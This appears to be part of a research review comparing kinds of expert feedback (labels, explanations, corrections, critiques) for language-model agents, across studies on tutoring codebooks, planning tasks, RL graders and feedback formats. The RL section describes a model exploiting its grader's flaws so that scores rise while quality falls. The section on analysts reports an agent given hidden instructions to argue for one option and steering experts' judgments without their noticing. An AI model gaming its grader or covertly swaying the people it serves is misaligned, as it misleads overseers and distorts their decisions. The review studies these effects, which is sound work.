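At TikTok Pay, the agent received labels, explanations and corrections mixed together, so the study could not rank them. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating them in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*. They asked two human experts to improve the same written rules in three ways and recorded how long each way took.

The rules belong to a project on how tutors teach mathematics. Language models read transcripts of online tutoring sessions and label each thing the tutor says (an utterance) with "none" or one of 29 teaching moves, such as giving a hint or praising effort. They follow a labelling guide called a codebook. Its entry for each move has a definition and room for clear examples, borderline cases and cases that fall outside the label.

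The two experts are experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates in the learning sciences. They finished a first version of the guide in January 2026. Over the next six months they labelled another 4,032 utterances, settled their disagreements and revised the guide as they went. Afterwards, He, Zhou and colleagues used these utterances to test how much a few hours of expert input could improve the January version.

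### Editing, answering and labelling

The experts gave their input in three ways:

- **Editing.** A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the guide. The experts compared the old and new text of an entry and accepted, rejected or changed each revision.
- **Answering questions.** The model wrote six questions about each entry, such as what must be present for the label to apply and how it differs from a similar label. The experts wrote answers without seeing any transcripts.
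- **Labelling with reasons.** The experts read contested utterances in context, chose a label for each and wrote down why.

After the second and third methods, GPT-5.6 Sol used the replies to rewrite the guide. In this report's terms, editing produces corrections of rules, answering produces explanations, and the third method produces both a label and an explanation.

### Six models choose the contested cases

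All three methods started from disagreement between models. He, Zhou and colleagues gave the January guide to six models from six companies, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had each label 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. Suppose a tutor says, "So you divided both sides by 3?" One model might label this as restating and another as checking the student's understanding, and it may be unclear from the guide which is right.

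The disagreement on an utterance u, written D(u), is the entropy of the six votes divided by its maximum, log 6. The score is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if all six differ. An even split between two labels scores 0.39, while a vote of four, one and one scores 0.48, so the score depends on both the number of competing labels and how close the vote is.

Each label also has a disagreement score, the average of D(u) over the utterances that received votes for it, weighted by the number of votes. The scores ranged from 0.64 for "revoicing" to 0.19 for telling a student that an answer is correct. Each method covered 12 labels (six per expert), with four each from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking by score.

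For the labelling method, a program picked ten utterances for each of the 12 labels. At each step it took the utterance that added the most competing labels not yet represented, breaking ties by disagreement score, so the experts saw many different confusions. They did not see the models' votes or the label for which the program had picked each utterance.

Labels with more disagreement were more difficult. Under the January guide, the weighted F1 score was 0.66 for the ten labels with the least disagreement and 0.30 for the ten with the most. But no group of experts labelled randomly chosen utterances for comparison, so the study does not show how much the selection rule contributed to the result.

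### Accuracy per hour of expert time

The same six models then labelled the test utterances with each version of the guide. He, Zhou and colleagues combined the six votes in eight ways and averaged the accuracy. The last column below shows the gain over the January guide divided by the two experts' total time.

| Guide | Minutes per expert | Accuracy | Gain in points | Gain per expert hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
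| January version | – | 53.4% | – | – |
| Rewritten by the model alone | 0 | 53.1% | −0.3 | – |
| Editing, best version | 53.1 | 53.7% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Answering questions, best version | 179.2 | 60.5% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Labelling with reasons | 169.0 | 64.9% | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| Experts' own July version | – | 57.8% | 4.4 | – |

Labelling with reasons gained about 1.7 times as much per hour as answering questions. The two methods took almost the same total time, in which the experts labelled 120 utterances at 2.8 minutes each and answered 72 questions at 5 minutes each. Each reply gained about 0.1 points under either method. An agent with a budget of 50 queries would therefore have little reason to prefer one method over the other, while an agent with a budget of two expert hours should ask for labels with reasons.

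The experts also found answering questions the most mentally demanding, rating its effort at 7 out of 7, against 5 for editing and 3.5 for labelling. They gave it another 7 for raising important distinctions they had not considered before, against 5.5 for labelling and 5 for editing. These are averages from only two people, but it makes sense that stating a general rule with no example in view is more tiring than judging a case. The extra effort could determine how many queries an expert with a full-time job answers.

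On the ten labels with the most disagreement, questions raised the F1 score from 0.30 to 0.53 and labelling raised it to 0.57. On the ten with the least disagreement, questions raised the score only from 0.66 to 0.67, while labelling raised it to 0.73. These ten labels make up more than half of the test and account for nearly two thirds of labelling's overall lead. Labelling may have helped more on them because the experts could assign any label to a contested utterance. Their replies covered 24 labels, twice as many as the program had targeted.

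The July guide scored lower than the guides from both of these methods, but this does not show that three hours can replace six months, because the experts who spent those three hours had already spent about 300 hours each on the project, by their own estimate, and had labelled the test utterances themselves. The test may also disadvantage the July guide. The experts did not revisit an utterance once they had agreed on it, so some earlier labels may conflict with rules they adopted later. The results suggest that people who already know a task well can pass on much of what they know in a few hours, if the agent asks about the right cases.

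### What else differed between the methods

Both experts edited first, then answered questions, then labelled, with one to two weeks between methods. Any benefit from practice would therefore have favoured labelling. Neither expert worked on the same target label with two methods, but questions about one label often mentioned others, so some learning could still have carried over.

With only two experts, the results may depend on their particular strengths. The two also disagreed early in the project, when they independently chose different labels for 336 of 825 utterances. In each case, at most one of them could have matched the label they finally agreed on (leaving aside the few utterances with more than one accepted label), so their first labels were right at most about 80 percent of the time on average. In the labelling method, only one expert gave an opinion on each utterance.

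The methods also differed in how many entries the model could rewrite. Three versions of question answering changed only 12 entries and scored between 55.2 and 58.0 percent. The best version could change 25, including entries that the experts had mentioned in passing, and this raised accuracy from 58.0 to 60.5 percent. Labelling changed 24, so its lead of 4.4 points over this version can't come from having more entries to revise. If anything, the comparison favours question answering, because 60.5 percent is the best of four attempts and labelling had only one.

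No method used labels without reasons, which is the most important gap for anyone comparing kinds of feedback. The 120 labels might have produced most of the gain by themselves, as labels did for ARIA at TikTok Pay. He, Zhou and colleagues could estimate the labels' contribution without more expert time by removing the reasons from the recorded replies and having the model rewrite the guide again. A comparison per hour of expert time would also require measuring how many minutes experts saved by leaving out the reasons.

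Each model labelled the test set once per guide. The statistical tests compare the eight ways of combining the votes, all applied to the same predictions. The tests show that labelling's lead does not depend on the voting method, but a different pair of experts, or another rewrite by the same model, might produce a different gap.

### Why the result for editing says little about corrections

Editing raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, or about 12 of the 4,032 utterances. Whether the edits helped or hurt depended on the text used for the 18 entries that no expert reviewed. When He, Zhou and colleagues combined the 12 edited entries with the January text for those 18, accuracy was 52.0 percent, lower than with the January guide. It was 53.7 percent when they used the model's own text instead.

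The experts also spent less than a third as much time on editing as on the other methods, and editing covered a different set of labels. Three hours of editing might have achieved more, but the results so far give little reason to expect a large improvement.

The larger problem is that the experts had to spot wrong guesses in fluent new definitions without working through the cases those definitions would affect. The model had to guess because it had no information about which side of a boundary the experts considered right. Their task was very different from correcting a step in the agent's handling of one case, as the compliance officer did for Ana Torres with the customer's record in view.

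People also seem to be poor at writing instructions for models. He, Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 20 people repeatedly rewrote a model's labelling instructions without correct answers to check against, and only nine improved its accuracy. In the two methods that worked, the experts supplied judgements and the model wrote the rules. The weak result is therefore evidence against asking experts to review rules drafted by a model. A test of corrections in general would show the experts a case with the agent's label and reasoning, let them fix the reasoning, and give them as much time as the other methods had.

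Models could not replace the experts in this project. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o imitated each expert using a profile drawn from the expert's doctoral thesis, and its labels matched those the experts had agreed on only 40 to 41 percent of the time. He, Zhou and colleagues also gave two copies of GPT-4o the experts' own conflicting labels for the 336 disputed utterances and had them debate. The copies reached the experts' eventual decision in 52 percent of cases without the profiles and 48 percent with them. A current model might do better, but the experts' agreed labels came from months of discussion that no model had access to.

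### Facts that people leave out

The two experts had to write a reason for every label, but people who answer an agent during a task can be much briefer. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared people's replies with those of a simulated user, a language model that had the same facts and instructions.

The Ask2Decide benchmark contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The agent receives a short request and a set of incomplete or outdated records. A human or simulated operator knows the missing facts. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return to the depot as late as 11:40, but the operator knows that it must be back by 10:00.

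The operator answers only questions about specific objects, such as "When must vehicle 1 be back?", and not general ones such as "Are there any other constraints?" The operator may send at most 15 messages, which is the query budget. The agent submits an initial plan and may revise it twice if the operator rejects it.

To study human replies, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants wrote 321 replies. They were not experts in routing or staffing, so the software gave them the facts as short notes and told them whether each plan would work.

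When a plan was wrong, 43 percent of human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with only 7 percent of the simulated user's replies. People often just rejected the plan or gave a hint, while the simulated user would state the fact, for example that vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00. A rejection counts as an explanation if it includes that fact, and otherwise it is only a label. An experiment with a simulated expert may therefore greatly overstate how many explanations an agent would get from the same number of real replies.

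Human operators' replies were about a third shorter than the simulated user's but contained slightly more facts on average (1.36 versus 1.24). This may help explain why fewer of the agent's initial plans were unworkable with people (33 percent) than with the simulated user (49 percent). After revisions, the shares were 8 percent with people and 6 percent with the simulated user. The missing facts did limited damage to the final plans because the agent could ask again and try another plan. An agent limited to two or three questions would have less chance to recover.

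Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator. A program first chooses whether to accept, reject, hint or correct, based on how often people did each. A language model then picks the relevant facts and writes a reply of typical human length. This operator withheld the correcting fact after 48 percent of wrong plans, and 1.1 percent of its answers were false or invented.

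Real experts may behave differently from these participants. A dispatcher who has to recall the 10:00 deadline, instead of reading it from a note, might forget to mention it. But a dispatcher whose passengers would be stranded has a much better reason to volunteer it than someone playing a role.

### Asking about facts that change the plan

An operator can't supply a useful fact before the first plan if the agent asks about something else. Ask2Decide measures this by calculating how much each missing fact matters. A plan x has a loss of 1 if nobody can carry it out. Otherwise its loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan:

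ℓ(x) = min{1, (f(x) − z) / |z|}

Here f(x) is the plan's cost and z is the lowest possible cost. For a missing fact h, the regret is the loss that the agent risks even with the safest plan it could choose without knowing h:

Δ_h = min over x of max{ℓ(x without h), ℓ(x with h)}

If one plan is best whether or not h holds, the regret is zero. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so an agent that knows the other facts gains nothing by asking about this price. The true price of maltose changes the best recipe and has a regret of 0.093.

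Many of the facts that affect the best plan have a "twin", a similar but irrelevant fact about another object. In the ride-planning task, vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds as important as vehicle 1's deadline but does not change the best plan. An agent that asks about everything will learn relevant facts and their twins equally often, while one that works out how each fact would affect its plan should mostly learn the relevant ones.

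Tang and colleagues tested four models on all 43 tasks with the more realistic simulated operator.

| Model | Questions per task | Initial plans that could not be carried out | Loss of initial plan | Loss if told every fact | Loss of final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
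| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

All four models planned much better when they started with every fact, so most of the loss came from missing information. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing. The other three showed a weak preference for useful facts. Before their first plan, they uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins.

On 17 large tasks, even this preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, compared with 3.3 on the easiest tasks, but learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered. A larger query budget would probably help little if the agent chose its questions the same way. Rules that select questions by how the answers would affect a decision address this weakness.

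The models differed more in how well they asked questions than their final plans show. GLM-5.3 Flash reduced its loss from 0.98 to 0.62 mainly by submitting plans and responding to the rejections. Each rejection is also a reply from the operator, so learning this way still uses the expert's time. A study that counted only explicit questions would overstate the model's efficiency.

### Analysts who adopted the agent's view

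An agent can miss what an expert leaves out, and it can also change what the expert thinks. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured this second effect in a randomised trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

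The work involved five decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
- compare farms by their adjusted levels or by their changes over time;
- assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme;
- weight farms by production or count them equally;
- recommend expanding the programme or ending it.

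In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The analysts did not know this. The agent made an honest case for its option, but it had hidden instructions to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent's assigned positions on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The agent could therefore influence the final recommendation through the earlier decisions.

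Many analysts probably had no view of their own when the agent gave its opinion. KIberblick reports that the agent spoke first on 77 percent of decisions, and that on 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed.

The analysts' reasons often came from the agent too. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

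Experts also defer to suggestions from other sources. The neuroscience magazine The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did, but the students admitted the influence and the professionals largely denied it. In another study, the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer's markings.

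Working with an agent also had clear benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes.

### Showing the expert the agent's draft

The trial raises a problem for any agent that includes its own proposal in a query. ARIA does this when it sends compliance experts its draft and its self-questioning. If an expert agrees, the draft may be right, or seeing it may have swayed the expert's judgment.

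A little deference to the agent's draft is enough to remove the benefit of asking. In the earlier example, where the agent is 80 percent sure, asking stops being worthwhile once 5 percent of the expert's answers are wrong. An expert who would always be right without seeing the draft reaches that error rate by accepting a quarter of the wrong drafts. If the expert accepted 60 percent of them, the average loss from asking would be 27, compared with 20 for acting alone.

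Deference to the agent's draft affects experts' explanations as well as their labels. If an expert's reason repeats the agent's own argument, the agent learns nothing from it but may store it as a rule that an expert has confirmed. If the rule is wrong, the agent would then apply it to later cases with more confidence. Asking several experts might not reveal the mistake, since they would all have seen the same draft.

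The 60 percent figure is probably too high for most expert queries. Both options in the trial were defensible, so switching was not an error. A compliance officer who knows that company policy accepts a year of birth has much firmer grounds to resist a bad draft. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and its agent had instructions to argue for one side. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

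Removing those instructions would not make an agent neutral. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. A company that used one model for all its queries would therefore tend to push its experts in the same direction.

Experts' deference to the model may also have contributed to the weak result for editing in the tutoring study. They saw the model's proposed text before judging it, whereas in the labelling method they saw none of the models' votes. The two methods differed in too many other ways for the study to show how much this mattered.

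Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before offering their own. An agent on a query budget could ask for the expert's view first by sending the case and the point it is unsure about, without its verdict. For Li Xiaoming, the fictional customer in the ARIA study, it would ask whether a missing nationality counts against a match, without mentioning that it had drafted "match". This keeps most of the time saved by a good summary, but the expert can't correct reasoning that the agent has not shown. The agent could reveal its draft after the expert has answered, but the expert would then have to look at the case again.

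A company could measure the effect of seeing a draft on its own experts by hiding the draft in a random half of queries. If experts disagreed with 25 percent of the hidden drafts but only 10 percent of the visible ones, seeing the draft would explain the difference. The experts might be deferring to wrong drafts, or the drafts might be drawing their attention to something they would have missed. To tell these apart, a second expert would have to review a sample of cases from both halves without seeing any drafts.

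## Experiments comparing labels, explanations and corrections from simulated experts

The studies with human experts don't show how much explanations add to labels alone. The TikTok Pay study removed explanations and corrections together in its labels-only condition, and the tutoring study never tried labels without reasons. A simulated expert makes this comparison easy. A language model can judge a case once and write down its verdict and reason, and the experimenter can then give one agent only the verdict and another agent both. The cases and the expert's knowledge are the same for both agents, and the expert doesn't tire or improve with practice between conditions. Runs are also cheap enough to cover thousands of queries.

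Simulated experts take up no human time, so these experiments mostly hold the number of replies equal. The simulated expert also usually has the correct answer or the grading criteria in its prompt. Tang and colleagues found that people often omit the decisive fact, and *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports that users of chat assistants resort to minimal comments when they have no easy way to specify what should change and where. The replies in the experiments below are therefore mostly fuller and more accurate than many of those an agent would get from a person.

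### Training against an imitation of the expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared scores with written critiques on two tasks with no answer key: writing short stories of about 1,000 words and planning the first experiment of an AI alignment research project. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, receives a score for each, and changes its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Learning directly from the expert took on the order of 100,000 scores, far more than a person could give. In their method, the expert assesses only some of the outputs, and a weaker model learns to imitate the expert and scores the rest.

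| Role | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Writing model | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Imitation grader | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Simulated expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |

The expert writes a detailed critique of each output and then gives it a score from 0 to 100.

At first, the expert tends to prefer the outputs that the imitation grader scores highly. With further training, the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. If the grader scores ornate language too highly, for example, the stories become more and more ornate. The grader's scores keep rising while the expert's scores fall, which is known as over-optimisation. To counter this, Ye and Benton train for a while, collect the expert's feedback on the latest outputs, update the grader and continue training.

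They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (S − S₀) / (S_max − S₀)

S is the expert's average score for the outputs after training, S₀ is the average before training, and S_max is the average after training directly on the expert's own scores. The full gap, S_max − S₀, was 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so recovering 35 percent of it is an improvement of about 14 points for stories or 6 for plans. An imitation grader given only the expert's instructions and no feedback recovered 8 percent of the gap for stories and 39 percent for plans.

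### Critiques and bare scores

For stories, Ye and Benton fine-tuned one imitation grader to reproduce the expert's whole assessment and another to predict only the score. Both learned from the same number of stories, 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more at each update. Training against the scores-only grader led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of each update. The grader that learned from full assessments needed an update only every 800 steps, and training against it recovered the entire gap.

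A further test removed the scores and kept the critiques. The imitation grader read the expert's critique of a story and wrote its own assessment and score. Ye and Benton then trained it to produce the same assessment without seeing the critique. With 3,000 stories at the start and 1,500 more per update, this recovered about 80 percent of the gap, the same as when the grader also saw the expert's scores. The number therefore added nothing measurable to the critique. (A critique also reveals whether the expert liked the story, so this was not an explanation without a verdict.)

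The comparison between critiques and bare scores is confounded because the critique grader writes out its reasoning before giving a score, while the scores-only grader outputs just a number. Writing out reasoning may improve a grader's judgement regardless of what it learned from the expert. A fairer baseline would write its own reasoning and learn only from the attempts whose scores were close to the expert's.

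Critiques would also take a person longer. Suppose an expert needs four minutes to read and score a story and another ten to write a critique, so that a critique takes 3.5 times as long as a score. The critique-only grader did well with less than a sixth as many stories as the scores-only grader, so critiques would still take less expert time in total. But at 14 minutes each, even the first 3,000 critiques would take 700 hours.

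*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar advantage. Its training method, GOLF, was about 2.2 times as sample-efficient as training on scores alone. GOLF also combines information from several attempts at the same task, so the gain may not come entirely from the feedback being in words.

### Rubrics, examples and fine-tuning

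The imitation grader can also learn through its prompt. Ye and Benton showed the expert model ten outputs, along with its own assessments and the imitation grader's, and had it write a rubric, a set of grading rules. The table compares this method with fine-tuning on full assessments, with sample counts relative to training directly on the expert's scores.

| Task | No feedback | Rubric in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
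|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 8% of the gap | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | 39% of the gap | About 35%, with 30 times fewer samples | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics clearly helped with stories, but for research plans they did no better than the expert's plain instructions. Nearly all the benefit came from the first rubric rather than later revisions. Putting complete graded examples in the prompt mostly didn't help, except in a version for stories that used separate examples for each topic. That version recovered about 35 percent of the gap with around 5,000 samples.

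Ye and Benton used only a small share of their expert queries to teach the rubrics. Each rubric drew on ten samples, but they used 800 more to measure how well the candidate rubrics for stories agreed with the expert, and 100 for each check for over-optimisation. An agent limited to 50 queries could produce a rubric this way but couldn't run either kind of test.

Fine-tuning the imitation grader for stories on a small number of assessments made it agree with the expert less than it had before. Agreement improved only with a larger set, and Ye and Benton recommend starting with thousands of assessments.

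The timing of the feedback mattered too. In one test, Ye and Benton retrained the writing model from scratch against imitation graders from different rounds. The graders from the second and third rounds led to full recovery, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not. Using the entire query budget at the start would therefore have missed the errors that training introduced.

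These results come from one or two runs per method, and runs with identical data still varied noticeably.

### Picking outputs for the expert to assess

Ye and Benton also tested whether careful selection made the expert's feedback more useful. From a pool of about 100 stories, they chose the few that would go into the imitation grader's prompt or serve as the basis for a rubric. They compared three selection rules:

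- random choice;
- variance, which picks the stories whose scores vary most when the imitation grader scores each one ten times (the standard deviation divided by the mean);
- disagreement, which picks the stories on which the expert and the imitation grader differ most, after comparing each story with others on the same topic.

Selecting by variance is a form of uncertainty sampling. Selecting by disagreement doesn't save the expert any time, because the expert has to score the whole pool first.

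Neither rule for selecting stories produced a grader that agreed with the expert more closely than random selection did, either at the start or after training had changed the stories. Two rubrics based on the same stories differed more than the selection rules did on average, so writing and testing several rubrics was a better use of effort than choosing the stories carefully.

This is weaker evidence against selection rules than it may seem. Ye and Benton measured agreement with the expert, not the quality of the final stories, and they tested selection only for the prompting methods, which use five or ten samples at a time. Random choice is also a stronger baseline here than in Lewis and Gale's search for rare categories, because a critique of any story gives some information about what the expert values.

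### Repairing a failed plan

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested feedback in a setting where an agent's individual steps can fail, whereas the expert returns stories and research plans as finished pieces. The agent plays small text adventures with three rooms and four objects. It submits a plan of up to four commands, and a program, which takes the place of the expert, runs the plan in the game. If the plan fails, the agent receives feedback and may try again, with four attempts in all.

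In one game, the agent's plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The program could report this in four ways:

- a raw error message, which gave the number of the failed command and stated that the game did not allow it;
- the location and text of the failed command, in labelled fields;
- the location, the text and a list of up to 12 commands that the game would allow at that point, written as prose;
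- the same content in labelled fields, with a name for the type of failure.

The table shows how many of 50 games each agent won, first before it had received any feedback and then in total.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, first attempt | Qwen, total | Llama-3.1-8B, first attempt | Llama, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error message | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Location and failed command | 11 | 18 | 8 | 9 |
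| With allowed commands, in prose | 9 | 35 | 6 | 29 |
| With allowed commands, in fields | 9 | 36 | 7 | 29 |

The two versions with allowed commands raised the success rate by 42 to 44 percentage points over the raw message. The gain came from the content, since prose and labelled fields worked almost equally well, though labelled fields led to slightly fewer attempts.

Adding the error's location to the feedback had almost no effect. Qwen did slightly better with it, but most of that lead appeared on the first attempt, before any feedback. The location fields mostly repeated what the agent already had, because every retry included the rejected plan and the raw message gave the number of the failed command. The result therefore doesn't show that locating an error is useless.

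The list of allowed commands is useful because it rules out nearly everything the agent might try, whereas the error message rules out one command. The list is neither an explanation nor a correction, since it gives no reason and doesn't pick a replacement, and most of the commands on it may not help to win the game. A compliance officer could similarly list the documents the company accepts instead of just rejecting the one the agent chose.

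More attempts did not make up for poor feedback. On 15 of the games, agents given raw messages won no more often with eight attempts than with four. In a separate check on 15 programming tasks, Qwen received no feedback because every first answer passed the single visible test, even though one of the answers was wrong.

### Editing the response instead of describing the error

An expert who knows how to fix an error can describe the fix in a new message or make it directly in the model's text. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. With in-place feedback, the expert rewrites the faulty passage and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues writing from there.

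In the main experiments, GPT-5-mini simulated the expert. For most tasks, it saw the correct answer and wrote a critique that identified the earliest serious error and suggested a fix, without revealing the answer. For in-place feedback, GPT-5-mini then used the critique to edit the model's response. Choi and colleagues added a condition in which the model received the edited text in a new message, with the whole earlier conversation still in its context. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved after nine rounds of feedback.

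| Task and model | Before feedback | Critique in a message | Edited text in a message | Edited in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Mathematics, Gemma-3-4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Graduate science, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Graduate science, Gemma-3-4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

The same editing method produced the text in the last two columns, so the gain of 1.6 to 8.0 points between them comes from letting the model continue from a clean response. The larger gains on science from critique to edited text are harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini is much stronger than the two models it was helping, so it may have added knowledge missing from the critique when it turned the critique into a finished passage. An expert who edits in place would also have to write that passage, which takes time.

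Choi and colleagues also tested critiques that identified the error without suggesting a fix. On the science questions, Qwen reached 23.0 percent with in-place feedback of this kind, compared with 69.1 percent when the critique included a fix. On mathematics, Gemma reached 72.2 percent, compared with 87.6 percent with a fix. Gemma could often work out a mathematical fix once it knew where the error was, but neither model could fill in much of the scientific knowledge it lacked.

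Leaving a mistake in the prompt can make a model repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six small models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When a failed command and its error message were added to the prompt, the probability that the models would repeat that command rather than choose one of three others rose from 0.06 to 0.54. About 83 percent of the effect came from the presence of the command's text alone, and replacing that text with a description of the failure removed 76 percent of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt was the worst remedy, because it restored the earlier prompt and the model often made the same choice. In-place feedback avoids both problems because it removes the mistake and also changes the prompt.

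However, discarding the record of earlier attempts can lower success. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and replaced their earlier attempts with a summary. This made little difference to programming but reduced success on health questions by 14.4 percentage points.

People seem to like editing in place. Choi and colleagues asked 15 published researchers to improve a model's summaries of papers they knew. The participants rated in-place feedback above ordinary messages on all five questions, and the largest difference was in fatigue. They gave the highest ratings to a version that let them choose either method for each change. Some used messages to restructure a summary and then fixed the details in place, since it is hard to edit a sentence without knowing what it should say.

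### Solved cases with and without reasons

An agent with a knowledge store can read a few solved cases before deciding a new one. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tested whether adding explanations makes such examples more useful. They gave four models six solved examples at a time, either with labels alone or with explanations from people or other language models. The table shows average accuracy in percent. In the last column, the models saw no examples but were told to reason step by step.

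| Task | Labels only | Human explanations | GPT-4o-mini explanations | o3-mini explanations | No examples, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 79.1 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 75.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 72.4 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| Sarcasm | 58.7 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 | 75.2 |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 | 80.6 |
| Judgements about causes | 61.9 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
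| School mathematics | 72.4 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 | 80.9 |

Human explanations made almost no difference on the two tasks that had them. On one of those tasks, o3-mini's explanations lowered accuracy by 11.6 points. Explanations helped greatly with sarcasm and logic, but the models did nearly as well on sarcasm with no examples when they reasoned step by step. Examples with explanations encourage a model to reason before it answers, which labels alone do not, so part of the benefit may come from that reasoning rather than from what the explanations say.

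Dhaini and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of explanations matters by swapping them, so that each example came with an explanation written for a different one. On sarcasm, accuracy with o3-mini's explanations fell by 6 points to about 76 percent, still far above the 58.7 percent for labels alone. On logic, accuracy with GPT-4o-mini's explanations fell by 18 points, so their content mattered more than on sarcasm.

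These tasks mostly require common sense and reasoning that a model already has, so the results provide little evidence about explanations of a company's private rules.

### Fine-tuning on reasons

Explanations can also harm fine-tuning if they crowd out the labels. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on Chinese tasks such as identifying a text's topic or its author's stance. Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial language model, was given the correct labels and wrote explanations for them. The table shows average accuracy in percent across five tasks.

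| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Reason, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then reason | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Labels and reasons as separate examples | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| The same, with labels and reasons weighted equally | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only the last method consistently beat labels alone. Training normally averages the error over all tokens, the short pieces of text that a model predicts one at a time. If a label has one token and its reason has 99, the label gets 1 percent of the weight. The last method averages the errors for labels and reasons separately and adds the two averages, so each gets half the weight.

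Reasons were more useful on types of task absent from training. The smallest model's accuracy on reading comprehension was 28.2 percent after training on labels from other tasks, and 39.4 percent when the training also included reasons. The model with 7 billion parameters improved only from 80.8 to 81.4 percent. The experiments used Qwen1.5, an old family of models, so the sizes at which reasons stop helping may be different for newer models.

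Shi and colleagues used the same reasons in every method, so a poor result did not mean that the reasons lacked useful information. If they had tried only the two most common methods, which put the reason directly before or after the label, they would have wrongly concluded that explanations make a model worse.

### Correct feedback that models do not use

Even a complete and correct explanation may fail to change a model's answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten chances to correct each wrong answer. In some runs, the model learned only that its answer was wrong. In others, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and a full solution where one existed, explained the error without revealing the final answer.

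Explanations helped much more than verdicts on hard problems. Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3 percent on a mathematics competition with explanations and 46.7 percent with verdicts. The difference was smaller on graduate science questions, with scores of 96.5 percent for explanations and 85.9 percent for verdicts.

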